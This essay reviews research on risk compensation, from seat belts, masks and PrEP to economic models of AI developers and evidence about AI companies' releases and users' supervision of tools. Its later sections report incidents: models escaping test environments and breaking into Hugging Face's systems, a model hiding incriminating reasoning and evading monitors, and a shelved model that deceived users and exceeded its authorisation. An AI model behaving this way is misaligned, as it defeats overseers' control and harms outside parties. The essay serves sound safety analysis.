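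Later studies of masks did not settle the question. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data and found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether the virus spread more or less as a result. A Dutch study, *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior*, found no such response. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood nearer to someone in a mask, but that this offset the mask's protection only partly at best.

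Economists such as Peltzman tend to expect some offset from any safety rule. Evans, who was not an economist and doubted their models, also concluded from 24 comparisons that behavioural responses were widespread in road traffic. But he put the offset share for compulsory seat belts between about −20% and 10%, where a negative share would mean that drivers became more careful.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Mantzari and colleagues describe the central idea of risk compensation as keeping to a target level of risk, which is Wilde's theory, and they accept that partial compensation may occur under some conditions. Economists count any offset as compensation, however small. An offset share of 5% would confirm Peltzman's prediction and also support Mantzari and colleagues' view that compensation rarely cancels the benefit for a whole population.

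The practical dispute is over what officials should do before they have good evidence. Rojas Castro and colleagues point out that, long before PrEP, people objected to the contraceptive pill, syphilis treatment and needle exchanges for fear that they would change behaviour. In 2015, when trials had already shown that PrEP worked, critics still argued that decision-makers needed to know more about people's responsibility to use condoms. These examples support the claim that the idea of risk compensation can obstruct useful measures, although Mantzari and colleagues do not estimate how long it delayed masks or how many infections resulted.

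Withholding a measure as effective as PrEP is likely to do more harm than any plausible change in behaviour. The argument for acting before knowing how behaviour will change is weaker when the measure's direct effect is small or uncertain, or when other people bear the added risk. Cloth masks in 2020 were closer to this weaker case, because researchers did not yet know how much protection the masks gave.

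## Models of how an AI developer responds to safer systems

No study has randomly assigned safeguards to AI companies, so arguments about how developers respond to safer systems rely heavily on mathematical models. In some of these models, developers take enough extra risk to offset about a quarter of a safety gain, while in others the extra risk exceeds the gain. The result depends largely on how much capability developers had been giving up to avoid an accident.

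### A developer with no rivals

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a deliberately simple model in which a developer chooses the capability, C, of the system it deploys. The system either works safely or causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. People outside the developer have already done an amount of safety work, S, and the probability of survival is e^(−C/S). Survival is certain at C = 0 and becomes less likely as capability rises, but more safety work makes it more likely at any capability above zero.

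If the system works safely, the developer's benefit is C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe, which has a benefit of zero. Trammell measures capability by its value to the developer, so each additional unit of C adds one unit of benefit. The developer's expected benefit is therefore e^(−C/S)(C + k).

More capability increases the benefit but lowers the chance of receiving it. Differentiating the expected benefit with respect to C gives e^(−C/S)[1 − (C + k)/S], which equals zero when C = S − k. If S ≤ k, any capability above zero lowers the expected benefit, so the developer deploys nothing. If S > k, the developer adds one unit of capability for each extra unit of safety work.

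The table shows the results for k = 1. The last two columns also assume that capability beyond 3 is of no use to the developer.

| Safety work, S | Capability chosen, no limit | Survival | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

Without the limit, every doubling of safety work makes catastrophe more likely. For example, if the developer stayed at C = 1 when S rose from 2 to 4, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 39% to 22%. Instead, the risk rises to 53%, an offset share of about 178%.

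The developer stops adding capability when one more unit would raise the benefit and lower the chance of survival by the same percentage. Doubling safety work, S, halves the percentage loss in survival from each added unit, so the developer continues until the percentage gain in benefit has also halved, which requires C + k to double. With k = 1, if C + k goes from 2 to 4, capability, C, triples from 1 to 3.

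The effect of safety work therefore depends on how the developer values life without AI. If the developer thinks it no better than the catastrophe (k = 0), capability rises exactly in step with safety work and the probability of survival stays at 0.37. The offset is complete even though the developer has no target level of risk of the kind Wilde proposed. More safety work raises the probability of survival only if the developer considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe. If k is positive, which Trammell regards as the most plausible case, more safety work lowers the probability of survival.

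The developer is acting in its own interest. Its expected benefit rises from 1.21 to 1.89 when S doubles from 2 to 4, much as Peltzman's drivers gain time by giving up some of their added safety. But other people also face the risk of catastrophe, and those who gain less from the AI than the developer does may end up worse off.

A developer that overestimates its safety takes even more risk. If it believes S is twice the true value, it chooses C = 2S − k. With S = 2 and k = 1, capability is 3 instead of 1, and survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61.

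The model omits crowding out, because the developer does no safety work of its own that it could cut back. It also omits the time a company needs to build and deploy a more capable system. Until the company does so, the safety work lowers the risk without any offset.

The exact numbers depend on the formula for survival. If survival were 1 − C²/S, a developer with k = 0 would keep survival at two-thirds for any S. The offset would still be complete, but at a different level of risk.

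### Why survival can fall and then recover

The basic model unrealistically sets no limit on how much capability the developer wants. Larger systems cost more to build and run, so even a developer with no fear of catastrophe would stop somewhere. If the limit is set at 3, the developer reaches it when S = 4. Further safety work then can't lead to more capability, and survival recovers to 0.69 at S = 8. Survival therefore falls and then rises as safety work increases.

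Trammell uses aviation as a comparison. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. The first improvements made flying common enough for deaths to rise. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and pilots had little reason to offset them by flying recklessly, because passengers get almost no benefit from it. Trammell suggests that NASCAR drivers compensate more than ordinary drivers because they have more to gain from speed.

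The effect also depends on the size of the safety advance. Raising S from 2 to 4 increases the risk, but raising it directly from 2 to 8 lowers the risk from 39% to 31%. The risk would have fallen to 12% if capability had stayed at 1, so the increase in capability offsets about 71% of the potential reduction. A developer that ignored the danger and started at the capability limit of 3 could not offset a safety gain by raising capability further, so doubling S from 2 to 4 would raise its probability of survival from 0.22 to 0.47.

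A cautious developer is safer than a reckless one at any given level of safety work, but new safety work can make the cautious developer less cautious. The same reasoning fits the fall in condom use after PrEP.

Some kinds of safety work avoid this problem. Trammell recommends work that makes the systems developers already intend to deploy safer, but not much more capable ones. Suppose a safeguard doubles S from 2 to 4 only for systems with a capability of 1 or less. The developer in the table then has no reason to go beyond 1, and survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78 with no offset. A rule that limits capability while safety work continues would also prevent compensation.

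### Whether developers are holding back

One reader of Trammell's article objected that developers showed little restraint. If companies were already building the most capable systems they could, they could not respond to safer systems by building more capable ones, so safety work would lower the risk. This objection is consistent with the model's logic and describes the limiting case, where the offset share is zero.

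The reader accepted that developers might hold back in the future, and that earlier safety research could then make them less worried. But the greatest danger in that situation may come from the developer that most underestimates the risk, because it will continue when the others stop. Much technical safety work, including tests of what a system can do, helps developers agree on how large the risk is. Such work could make everyone safer even when a pure improvement in safety would backfire.

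Trammell agreed that fear of accidents was not constraining developers much at the time, and said he did not know whether the effect would be large for AI. But he expected restraint to grow if developers could build systems with enormous potential benefits and large risks. He was glad if most safety work really did improve shared knowledge of the risk, and thought concern about compensation could be a reason to keep the work focused on that.

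The point about shared knowledge is strongest when the research reveals dangers that some developers had missed. Convincing evidence that a system is safer than developers feared could instead lead all of them to go further at once.

### Competition between developers

Trammell's developer has no rivals, but *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models several competing developers. At a given state of knowledge, a developer can make its system perform better only by accepting more risk. A safety advance reduces the risk at each level of performance, but it also lets a developer field a better-performing system without taking more risk than before.

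Modeling Cooperation, the group that helped build the app, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case in which researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems act on people's values, and tell every relevant company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before. Competition can produce this result because each company uses the advance to try to outperform the others.

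Adding a rival to Trammell's model raises the capability that each developer chooses and lowers the chance of survival. Suppose that two identical developers compete, each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined capability, and only the winner deploys its system. The loser gets k if everyone survives. In equilibrium, each developer chooses capability C = 1.5S − k, where S is the level of safety, while a lone developer chooses S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, each competitor chooses a capability of 2 and the probability of survival is 0.37, compared with 0.61 for a lone developer. If S doubles to 4, each competitor chooses 5 and the probability of survival falls to 0.29.

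A safety advance can raise the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation describes this outcome as highly unlikely in practice. In the group's model, it happens only if the advance works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. The example with two developers relies on similar assumptions. A more typical result is that competition erodes some or all of the safety benefit.

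Safety advances do reduce risk when companies have reached what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further gains in performance are too expensive to be practical. In the example, if useful capability is limited to 3, the two rivals reach the limit when S is about 2.7, whereas a lone developer reaches it only when S is 4. Competition makes the rivals more dangerous at first, but further safety work also starts to help sooner. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious. It adds that some compensation could return if a safety advance also helped researchers extend the boundary.

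*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a related contest in which developers divide computing power between performance and safety. The effect of more computing power depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, which the paper measures with a parameter, θ. Suppose that safety and performance each improve with the square root of the computing power spent on them, and a developer quadruples its spending on both. Its odds of avoiding disaster rise by 41% if θ is 0.5, but fall by 29% if θ is 1.5. Cheaper computing power can therefore make a race more dangerous even when developers spend more on safety.

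### Newer models of a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates a partial offset in a model of three competing companies. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its systems more capable. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

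In Gan's baseline, the companies spend half their computing power on capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The table shows what happens when the same amount of safety research produces more knowledge.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies keep their old pace | Research share they choose | Risk after they respond | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times baseline | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
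| 1.5 times baseline | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice baseline | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The offset share is lower in the last row than in the middle one because by then the companies are devoting everything to capability research except a fixed 5% for safety, so they cannot speed up any further. The limit in Trammell's model has the same effect.

Gan also compares the race with a common rule that sets one pace for all the companies and maximises their joint value. Under this rule, they devote only 0.06% of their computing power to capability research. When safety research becomes 1.25 times as productive, that share nearly quadruples to 0.22%, while racing companies increase theirs by only about a fifth. Trammell's model would suggest this larger response from restrained companies, but the risk under the rule still falls from 5.8% to 4.9%.

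These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% risk from another group's worked example and chose a value for the importance of winning that would make the companies use half their computing power for research. The model fixes spending on safety, so it cannot show whether companies would cut that spending. But the model shows that compensation need not be complete, even in a fierce race.

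Some safety advances could have a more abrupt effect. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse two firms that can race or pace themselves. Knowledge of how to make AI safe grows steadily, and the firms face no risk while their capabilities stay within what that knowledge can handle, but beyond that point a disaster could end both firms' profits. Both firms race when the danger is low, while pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each expects the other to do.

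Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' maximum speed. If the risk of disaster while racing is constant, both firms do better by pacing when that risk is above 5% a year. A safety measure that cuts the risk from 6% to 4% makes racing more profitable than pacing for both. If they had been pacing and switch to racing, the actual risk rises from zero to 4% a year.

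Faster progress in safety has the opposite effect. If safety knowledge advances at 80% of the firms' maximum speed, the firms give up less growth by pacing, and they do better by pacing whenever the risk is above 2% a year. A measure that makes recklessness less dangerous can therefore encourage racing, while research that lets firms safely advance faster encourages restraint. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

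### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give a different reason why safety measures might do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a minor injury into a possible death. The three philosophers argue from four premises that safety measures may likewise make an AI failure more harmful.

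1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
3. **Comparison.** We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. **Common decency.** We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

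If all four are true, we should not provide the safety measures. The argument does not apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time. Cappelen and colleagues present the conclusion as a puzzle for anyone who finds it unacceptable, and consider three kinds of reply.

Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable they can become. Near-perfect safety also requires precise control, while almost any careless use of great power can cause damage. Even if AI helps improve safety, its power to protect and to harm may fluctuate, and a brief imbalance could be disastrous.

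These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't show that failure is certain. Suppose that without a safety measure a failure is certain and kills 100,000 people, while with the measure the first failure comes later and kills 150,000. If failure remains certain, the measure causes 50,000 more deaths. But if the measure creates a 40% chance that no failure ever happens, expected deaths fall to 90,000. When failure isn't certain, the measure raises expected deaths only if it increases the damage by a larger factor than it reduces the probability of failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the potential damage may have no limit, but that is a further assumption.

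Advocates of mitigation challenge the second premise because they want to limit the damage when AI fails, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral against a virus released by an AI, can be valuable. But they doubt that it could contain the worst disasters, because it depends on the same fallible people and some harm is irreversible. If mitigation also delays failures, those failures may be worse when they come. They concede that a measure can both prevent and mitigate, like handles fixed to the rock that the climber can grab as she falls. Such a measure might be worthwhile even though she climbs higher.

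Holists argue against focusing on the first failure, because a serious failure might teach people enough to prevent later ones, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the eventual disaster. Cappelen and colleagues answer that lessons may come too slowly and that the long-term benefits are highly speculative.

Cappelen and colleagues find another holist reply harder to dismiss. Suppose that a terrorist will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and that we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the first attack is now on the town, but it makes the overall outcome better. They classify holism as a challenge to the comparison premise, but this example undermines the getting-worse premise, because the first disaster is worse while the overall outcome is better. They answer that with AI, an early disaster might prompt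 precautions that prevent a later one, and that safety measures might attract funding and bring the final disaster sooner. They accept that the balance is complicated.

In an online discussion of Cappelen and colleagues, one reader objected that they had overlooked a pause in AI development, the main measure many safety advocates want. A pause would keep the climber near the ground, so the argument's own premises support it. Another reader acknowledged that the argument applied to their own proposed alignment methods, but said people were rushing ahead even without promising methods. If developers will build powerful systems anyway, withholding safety measures may not make the first failure any smaller, and the comparison premise would then fail.

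Risk compensation can occur without certain failure, as in Trammell's model, where a catastrophe is equally bad at every level of capability but its probability changes. The climbing argument instead assumes that failure is certain and that the amount of damage changes. It holds even if nobody becomes less careful, because a system that runs longer before failing can become more powerful under an unchanged plan. Evidence that developers do not respond to safer systems by taking more risk would therefore count against risk compensation but not against the climbing argument.

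### When only cautious companies adopt safeguards

A 2026 essay, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that safety research can backfire for another reason. (P(doom) is informal shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) It assumes that, without regulation, cautious companies adopt more of the new safeguards than reckless ones. Safeguards slow development, because tests use computing power and a failed test may force a company to retrain its model. Reckless companies therefore pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better systems to improve faster still. Since they are also more likely to cause a catastrophe, the total risk can rise.

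Suppose a cautious company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it leads the race, a reckless company has a 40% chance, and each is equally likely to lead. The total risk is 25%. A new safeguard halves the cautious company's risk to 5%, which would reduce the total to 22.5% if nothing else changed. But if the safeguard slows the company so much that its chance of leading falls to 20%, the total rises to 33%. The safeguard increases the total risk if the cautious company's chance of leading falls below about 43%.

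The harm here comes from a change in which company leads, not from risk compensation. Neither company has taken more risk in response to being safer. The cautious company is safer than before, and the reckless one has not changed. Roads could become more dangerous in a similar way if a safety device slowed careful taxi drivers and their passengers switched to reckless drivers.

The essay says its weakest premise may be that cautious companies develop more slowly. Businesses may prefer to buy from safer companies, which would give those companies more money for computing power. A reckless company might suffer a failure that sets it back further than testing would have, and better research could make the tests cheaper. The essay also acknowledges that the leading companies had similar capabilities despite their differences on safety, which suggests that caution had not yet slowed any of them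 much.

The two problems also need different remedies. The essay recommends more advocacy and policy work so that governments enforce safeguards on every company. This would stop reckless companies from gaining an advantage by refusing safeguards, but it might not stop compensation. In Gan's model, when all three companies must devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the requirement allows. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same share devoted to safety and a common limit on the pace of research, it falls to 4%.

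## What AI companies and users have done as safeguards improved

An AI company would be compensating if better safeguards led it to release a more capable system, release a system more widely or drop other precautions. Causation is the hardest part to check. Companies release stronger systems every few months and keep improving their safeguards, so capabilities and safeguards would improve together even if neither affected the other. Users would be compensating if they checked a system's work less, or gave it more access, because they believed it had become safer.

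### Release rules that depend on safeguards

The leading developers have published rules that link release to safeguards. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compares 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set capability thresholds, which describe abilities dangerous enough to require extra protection. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), emerging laws increasingly use these policies to hold companies to account.

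OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls for a review of the safety evidence before the external launch of a model that reaches one of its critical capability levels.

Rules like these are designed to allow riskier systems as safeguards improve. If a company released whatever systems kept the remaining risk just below a fixed ceiling, it would be holding risk at a target level, as Wilde thought drivers do, though its target would be written down. In practice, the policies mostly require safeguards to be sufficient, which leaves room for judgement.

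Total risk can still fall when a company uses better safeguards to release a stronger model. Suppose a model would cause 100 units of harm without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 90% of this, leaving 10 units. Researchers then find safeguards that prevent 97%, and the company uses them to release a stronger model that would cause 300 units without safeguards. The new model would cause 9 units of harm.

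| What the company releases | Remaining harm | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old safeguards | 10 | – |
| Old model, better safeguards | 3 | 0% |
| Stronger model, better safeguards | 9 | 86% |
| Stronger model, better safeguards, twice the use | 18 | 214% |

In the third row, harm falls slightly even though the company released a more dangerous model. In the last row, wider use makes the outcome worse than before. But if the company would have released the stronger model with the old safeguards anyway, the harm would have been 30 units, and the better safeguards would have cut it to 9 with no offset. The same release can therefore count as severe compensation or none, depending on what the company would otherwise have done.

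Such a table is hard to fill in for a real system like GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it in September 2026 with stronger protections than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had.

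In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. If those rates held in ordinary use, harm would fall unless attempts became more frequent, or each success more damaging because the model was more capable, by a combined factor of about 4.8.

If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would almost always succeed at least once with Sol, and 59% of the time with Astra. Astra's advantage would shrink from a factor of 4.8 to about 1.7. OpenAI also makes the model more cautious with users it flags as high-risk, which should make repeated attempts harder.

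Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports that defenders can also use the released model to review and patch code, but that it refuses more advanced tasks, such as demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. A full estimate of the model's effect on risk would have to include the attacks that this defensive work prevents.

OpenAI released Astra with one precaution weakened and others strengthened, and nobody has a common scale for combining these changes. The company reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But Astra was also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to try. OpenAI responded by monitoring more of the model's activity and looking for methods that rely less on its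 written reasoning.

### Clauses about competitors

Some policies also depend on what rivals do. Under its revised framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a provision that drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind could likewise make its adoption of some measures depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

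Such clauses have a reasonable justification, because if criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, keeping a similar one off the market prevents little additional harm. However, the company that wants to release its model also decides whether the conditions are met. If two companies have the same clause, each can cite the other's conduct as a reason to relax.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to hold back models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping would achieve little if competitors carried on. Its revised policy still committed it to delay development, but only if it considered itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

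Relaxing a rule because a rival is reckless is not risk compensation, since the company's own system has not become safer, but it does change how much compensation is possible. Under a strict rule, a company withholds a model until better safeguards allow its release. If the company would release the model either way, better safeguards do not cause the release, so the offset share is lower. The total risk may still be higher, as it is for the reckless developer in Trammell's model.

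### Whether safety now restrains release

In 2024, Trammell thought that safety concerns were not holding developers back much. Events at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that this has changed.

In July, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI found that Astra might reach the company's Critical level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. The company also put its largest planned run on hold. Its expanded monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored.

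On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed what a user had authorised.

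The decision had a commercial cost. It came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also notes signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which makes it less likely that the announcement was a publicity stunt. But a model that misreports its actions and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so OpenAI might have withdrawn it to protect customers' trust even if nobody had feared a catastrophe.

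The delay was also fairly short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. It described a further pause in training and evaluating OpenAI's most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Models must also pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before public release.

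These controls increasingly apply before release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its eventual goal is to produce safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but it acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI will be difficult. A company that follows such a rule will train stronger models sooner when its safety evidence improves, so risk compensation could begin during development.

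The pauses and the shelved model are good evidence of restraint, which makes compensation possible, but they do not show that compensation has occurred. Showing that would require comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with the model OpenAI would have released by November if its alignment methods had been worse. The public record is consistent with two possibilities. OpenAI might have held back an equally capable model, in which case the better methods allowed a riskier release. Or it might have released much the same model with more of its faults uncorrected, in which case the better methods simply made users safer.

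OpenAI's restraint also followed bad news about safety, while risk compensation is a response to good news. The two responses may differ in size, because a company might slow down sharply after an embarrassing breach but speed up only cautiously when a new safeguard works.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Citing safeguards as a reason to keep going is close to what risk compensation would look like, but it would also be sensible if the safeguards were in fact better. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they were, since Anthropic too had reported models escaping test environments. The two companies also differed in their models, finances and release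 plans, so comparing their decisions reveals little about the effect of safeguards.

Safeguards can also spread to cheaper models as those become more capable. On the day OpenAI's decision became public, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model whose cyber abilities approached those of its stronger models. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that it was the first Sonnet model with cyber safeguards that Anthropic had previously kept for the stronger ones (吕, 2026, *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*). Having the safeguards ready may have made Anthropic more willing to sell those abilities at a lower price, or Anthropic may have planned the model first and added the safeguards afterwards.

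Researchers would have better evidence if a safeguard reached some companies or products earlier than others for reasons unrelated to the companies' release plans. They could then compare what each company released and when, as they did with states that passed seat belt laws at different times. Internal records of release decisions would also help, especially if staff had written down what they planned to do before they knew how well a safeguard worked.

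### Training on human feedback

Trammell suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would have. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer.

An early OpenAI decision gives the idea some support. OpenAI limited access to GPT-3 with a waiting list when it launched the model in 2020. It removed the list in November 2021 and said that progress with safeguards had made this possible, including models that followed instructions better, a content filter and clearer rules for developers. This explanation, that safety progress allowed a wider release, matches the response Trammell had in mind, although companies also have an interest in presenting commercial decisions as responsible ones.

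The main difficulty is that human feedback made models much more useful as well as safer. In a 2022 experiment by OpenAI, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach. Even a company with no interest in safety would have wanted to release a model that customers liked much more. This problem hardly arises in the road studies, because seat belts do not make a car faster.

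Human feedback therefore probably led to wider use of more capable systems, but it is unknown how much of this happened because people felt safer. If most of it came from higher demand, human feedback was more like a capability improvement that also had a safety benefit.

### Whether users check less

Safer systems can also change their users' behaviour. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Risk compensation would produce this pattern, but people may also have trusted the AI more on easy tasks, which needed less thought anyway. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of how hard they had thought.

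Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined usage records to see how people supervised Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. However, experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every action to watching for signs of trouble.

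This could make supervision better or worse. It could help because someone who approves dozens of harmless actions may stop reading them, and an experienced user may know when to step in. But a user who interrupts only after something looks wrong may be too late to prevent an irreversible mistake. Self-selection is also likely, because people who distrusted the tool may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

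Some technical safeguards are designed to replace checking by the user. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic described a sandbox that restricts the files and websites Claude Code can reach. In the company's own use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. The user gives up one precaution because another has made it less necessary, as PrEP users did when they gave up condoms.

The safety lost when users stop checking depends on how well they had been checking. Suppose the tool would take 100 harmful actions and a sandbox blocks 90% of them. If tired users had been catching only 20%, 80 got through before the sandbox. With it, 8 would get through if they kept checking and 10 if they stopped, an offset share of about 3%. If careful users had been catching 80%, 20 got through before. With the sandbox, 2 would get through if they kept checking and 10 if they stopped. The offset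 share would be 44%, though the users would still be safer than before.

People also fail to catch errors even when they know AI can be wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive either sound advice from an AI model or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Doctors who received the faulty advice scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the others, although all of them had been trained to use AI critically. The experiment did not vary how reliable the system appeared, so it cannot show whether doctors would have checked less if the system had seemed safer.

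Field data on programmers look more reassuring at first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, but the company did not later reverse a larger share of them.

Even if a team keeps reversing 2% of its changes, its failures will double from 2 to 4 when it makes 200 changes instead of 100. The measure also counts only mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. If reviewers became less careful, they might let more faults through and find fewer later. The company's order to produce more was a separate reason to spend less time on each change, so a fall in checking would not have been good evidence that developers felt safer. The study is evidence against a large rise in obvious failures, but it is weaker evidence about hidden security flaws.

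In a direct test, researchers would give all users the same system and tell a random subset, truthfully, that it had passed additional safety checks. They could plant errors and see whether those users caught fewer of them. To calculate an offset share, they would also need to know how many errors the checks had prevented.

### Developers compared with drivers and patients

The road and health studies suggest that people compensate more when they notice they are protected, want something the danger had kept them from, and are free to pursue it. AI developers resemble different groups in those studies on different conditions.

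| Group | Awareness of the protection | What more risk brings | Freedom to respond | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drivers | High for belts, low for hidden parts | A little time, some pleasure | High, within traffic law and conditions | Occupants and other road users |
| Racing drivers | High | Better results | High, within race rules | Drivers, crews and spectators |
| PrEP users | High | Sex without condoms | Often high, but partners matter | Users and partners |
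| Vaccinated adolescents | Often low | Little, since few feared HPV | Limited by age and circumstances | Themselves and partners |
| AI developers | High, but effectiveness is uncertain | Revenue, influence and a lead over rivals | High, within their own rules, the law and computing power | Largely people outside the company |
| AI users | Low for hidden safeguards, higher for visible reliability | Time saved | High, unless an employer requires checks | Users and people affected by their work |

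AI developers differ from ordinary drivers mainly in knowing more about their safeguards and having more to gain from taking risks. A developer tests its own safeguards, can plan a release around them, and may gain a large share of a market by releasing a model first. The finding that drivers offset only a small part of the benefit of seat belts is therefore weak evidence that developers would offset little of the benefit of their safeguards.

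Racing drivers are closer on both points, but they risk their own bodies, and pain and fear probably limit how much risk they will take. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, much of the immediate harm fell on another company. Racing also has organisers who can make every team use the same equipment and stop a race after a crash. No one has comparable authority over all AI developers, and Jackson objects that OpenAI alone decided whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

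PrEP is the best example of a safeguard removing a restraint that people disliked, but the comparison with AI fails in two ways. Trials measured how well PrEP worked, but safety tests of a model cannot measure protection against a catastrophe that has never happened, so a developer may act as if it had more protection than it does. Exposure can also grow further with AI, because a company with enough computers can run ten times as many copies of a model, while few PrEP users could increase their exposure tenfold.

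Of the groups discussed, adolescents vaccinated against HPV are the least like AI developers. The vaccine removed almost nothing that had been restraining them, whereas OpenAI says that safety requirements are now delaying its models. The HPV results may apply better to ordinary AI users, who seldom know whether a company has encrypted its model or isolated its training computers. That comparison is also incomplete, because a girl cannot feel her vaccine working from day to day, whereas a user who sees an AI system give a hundred good answers in a row may well stop checking.
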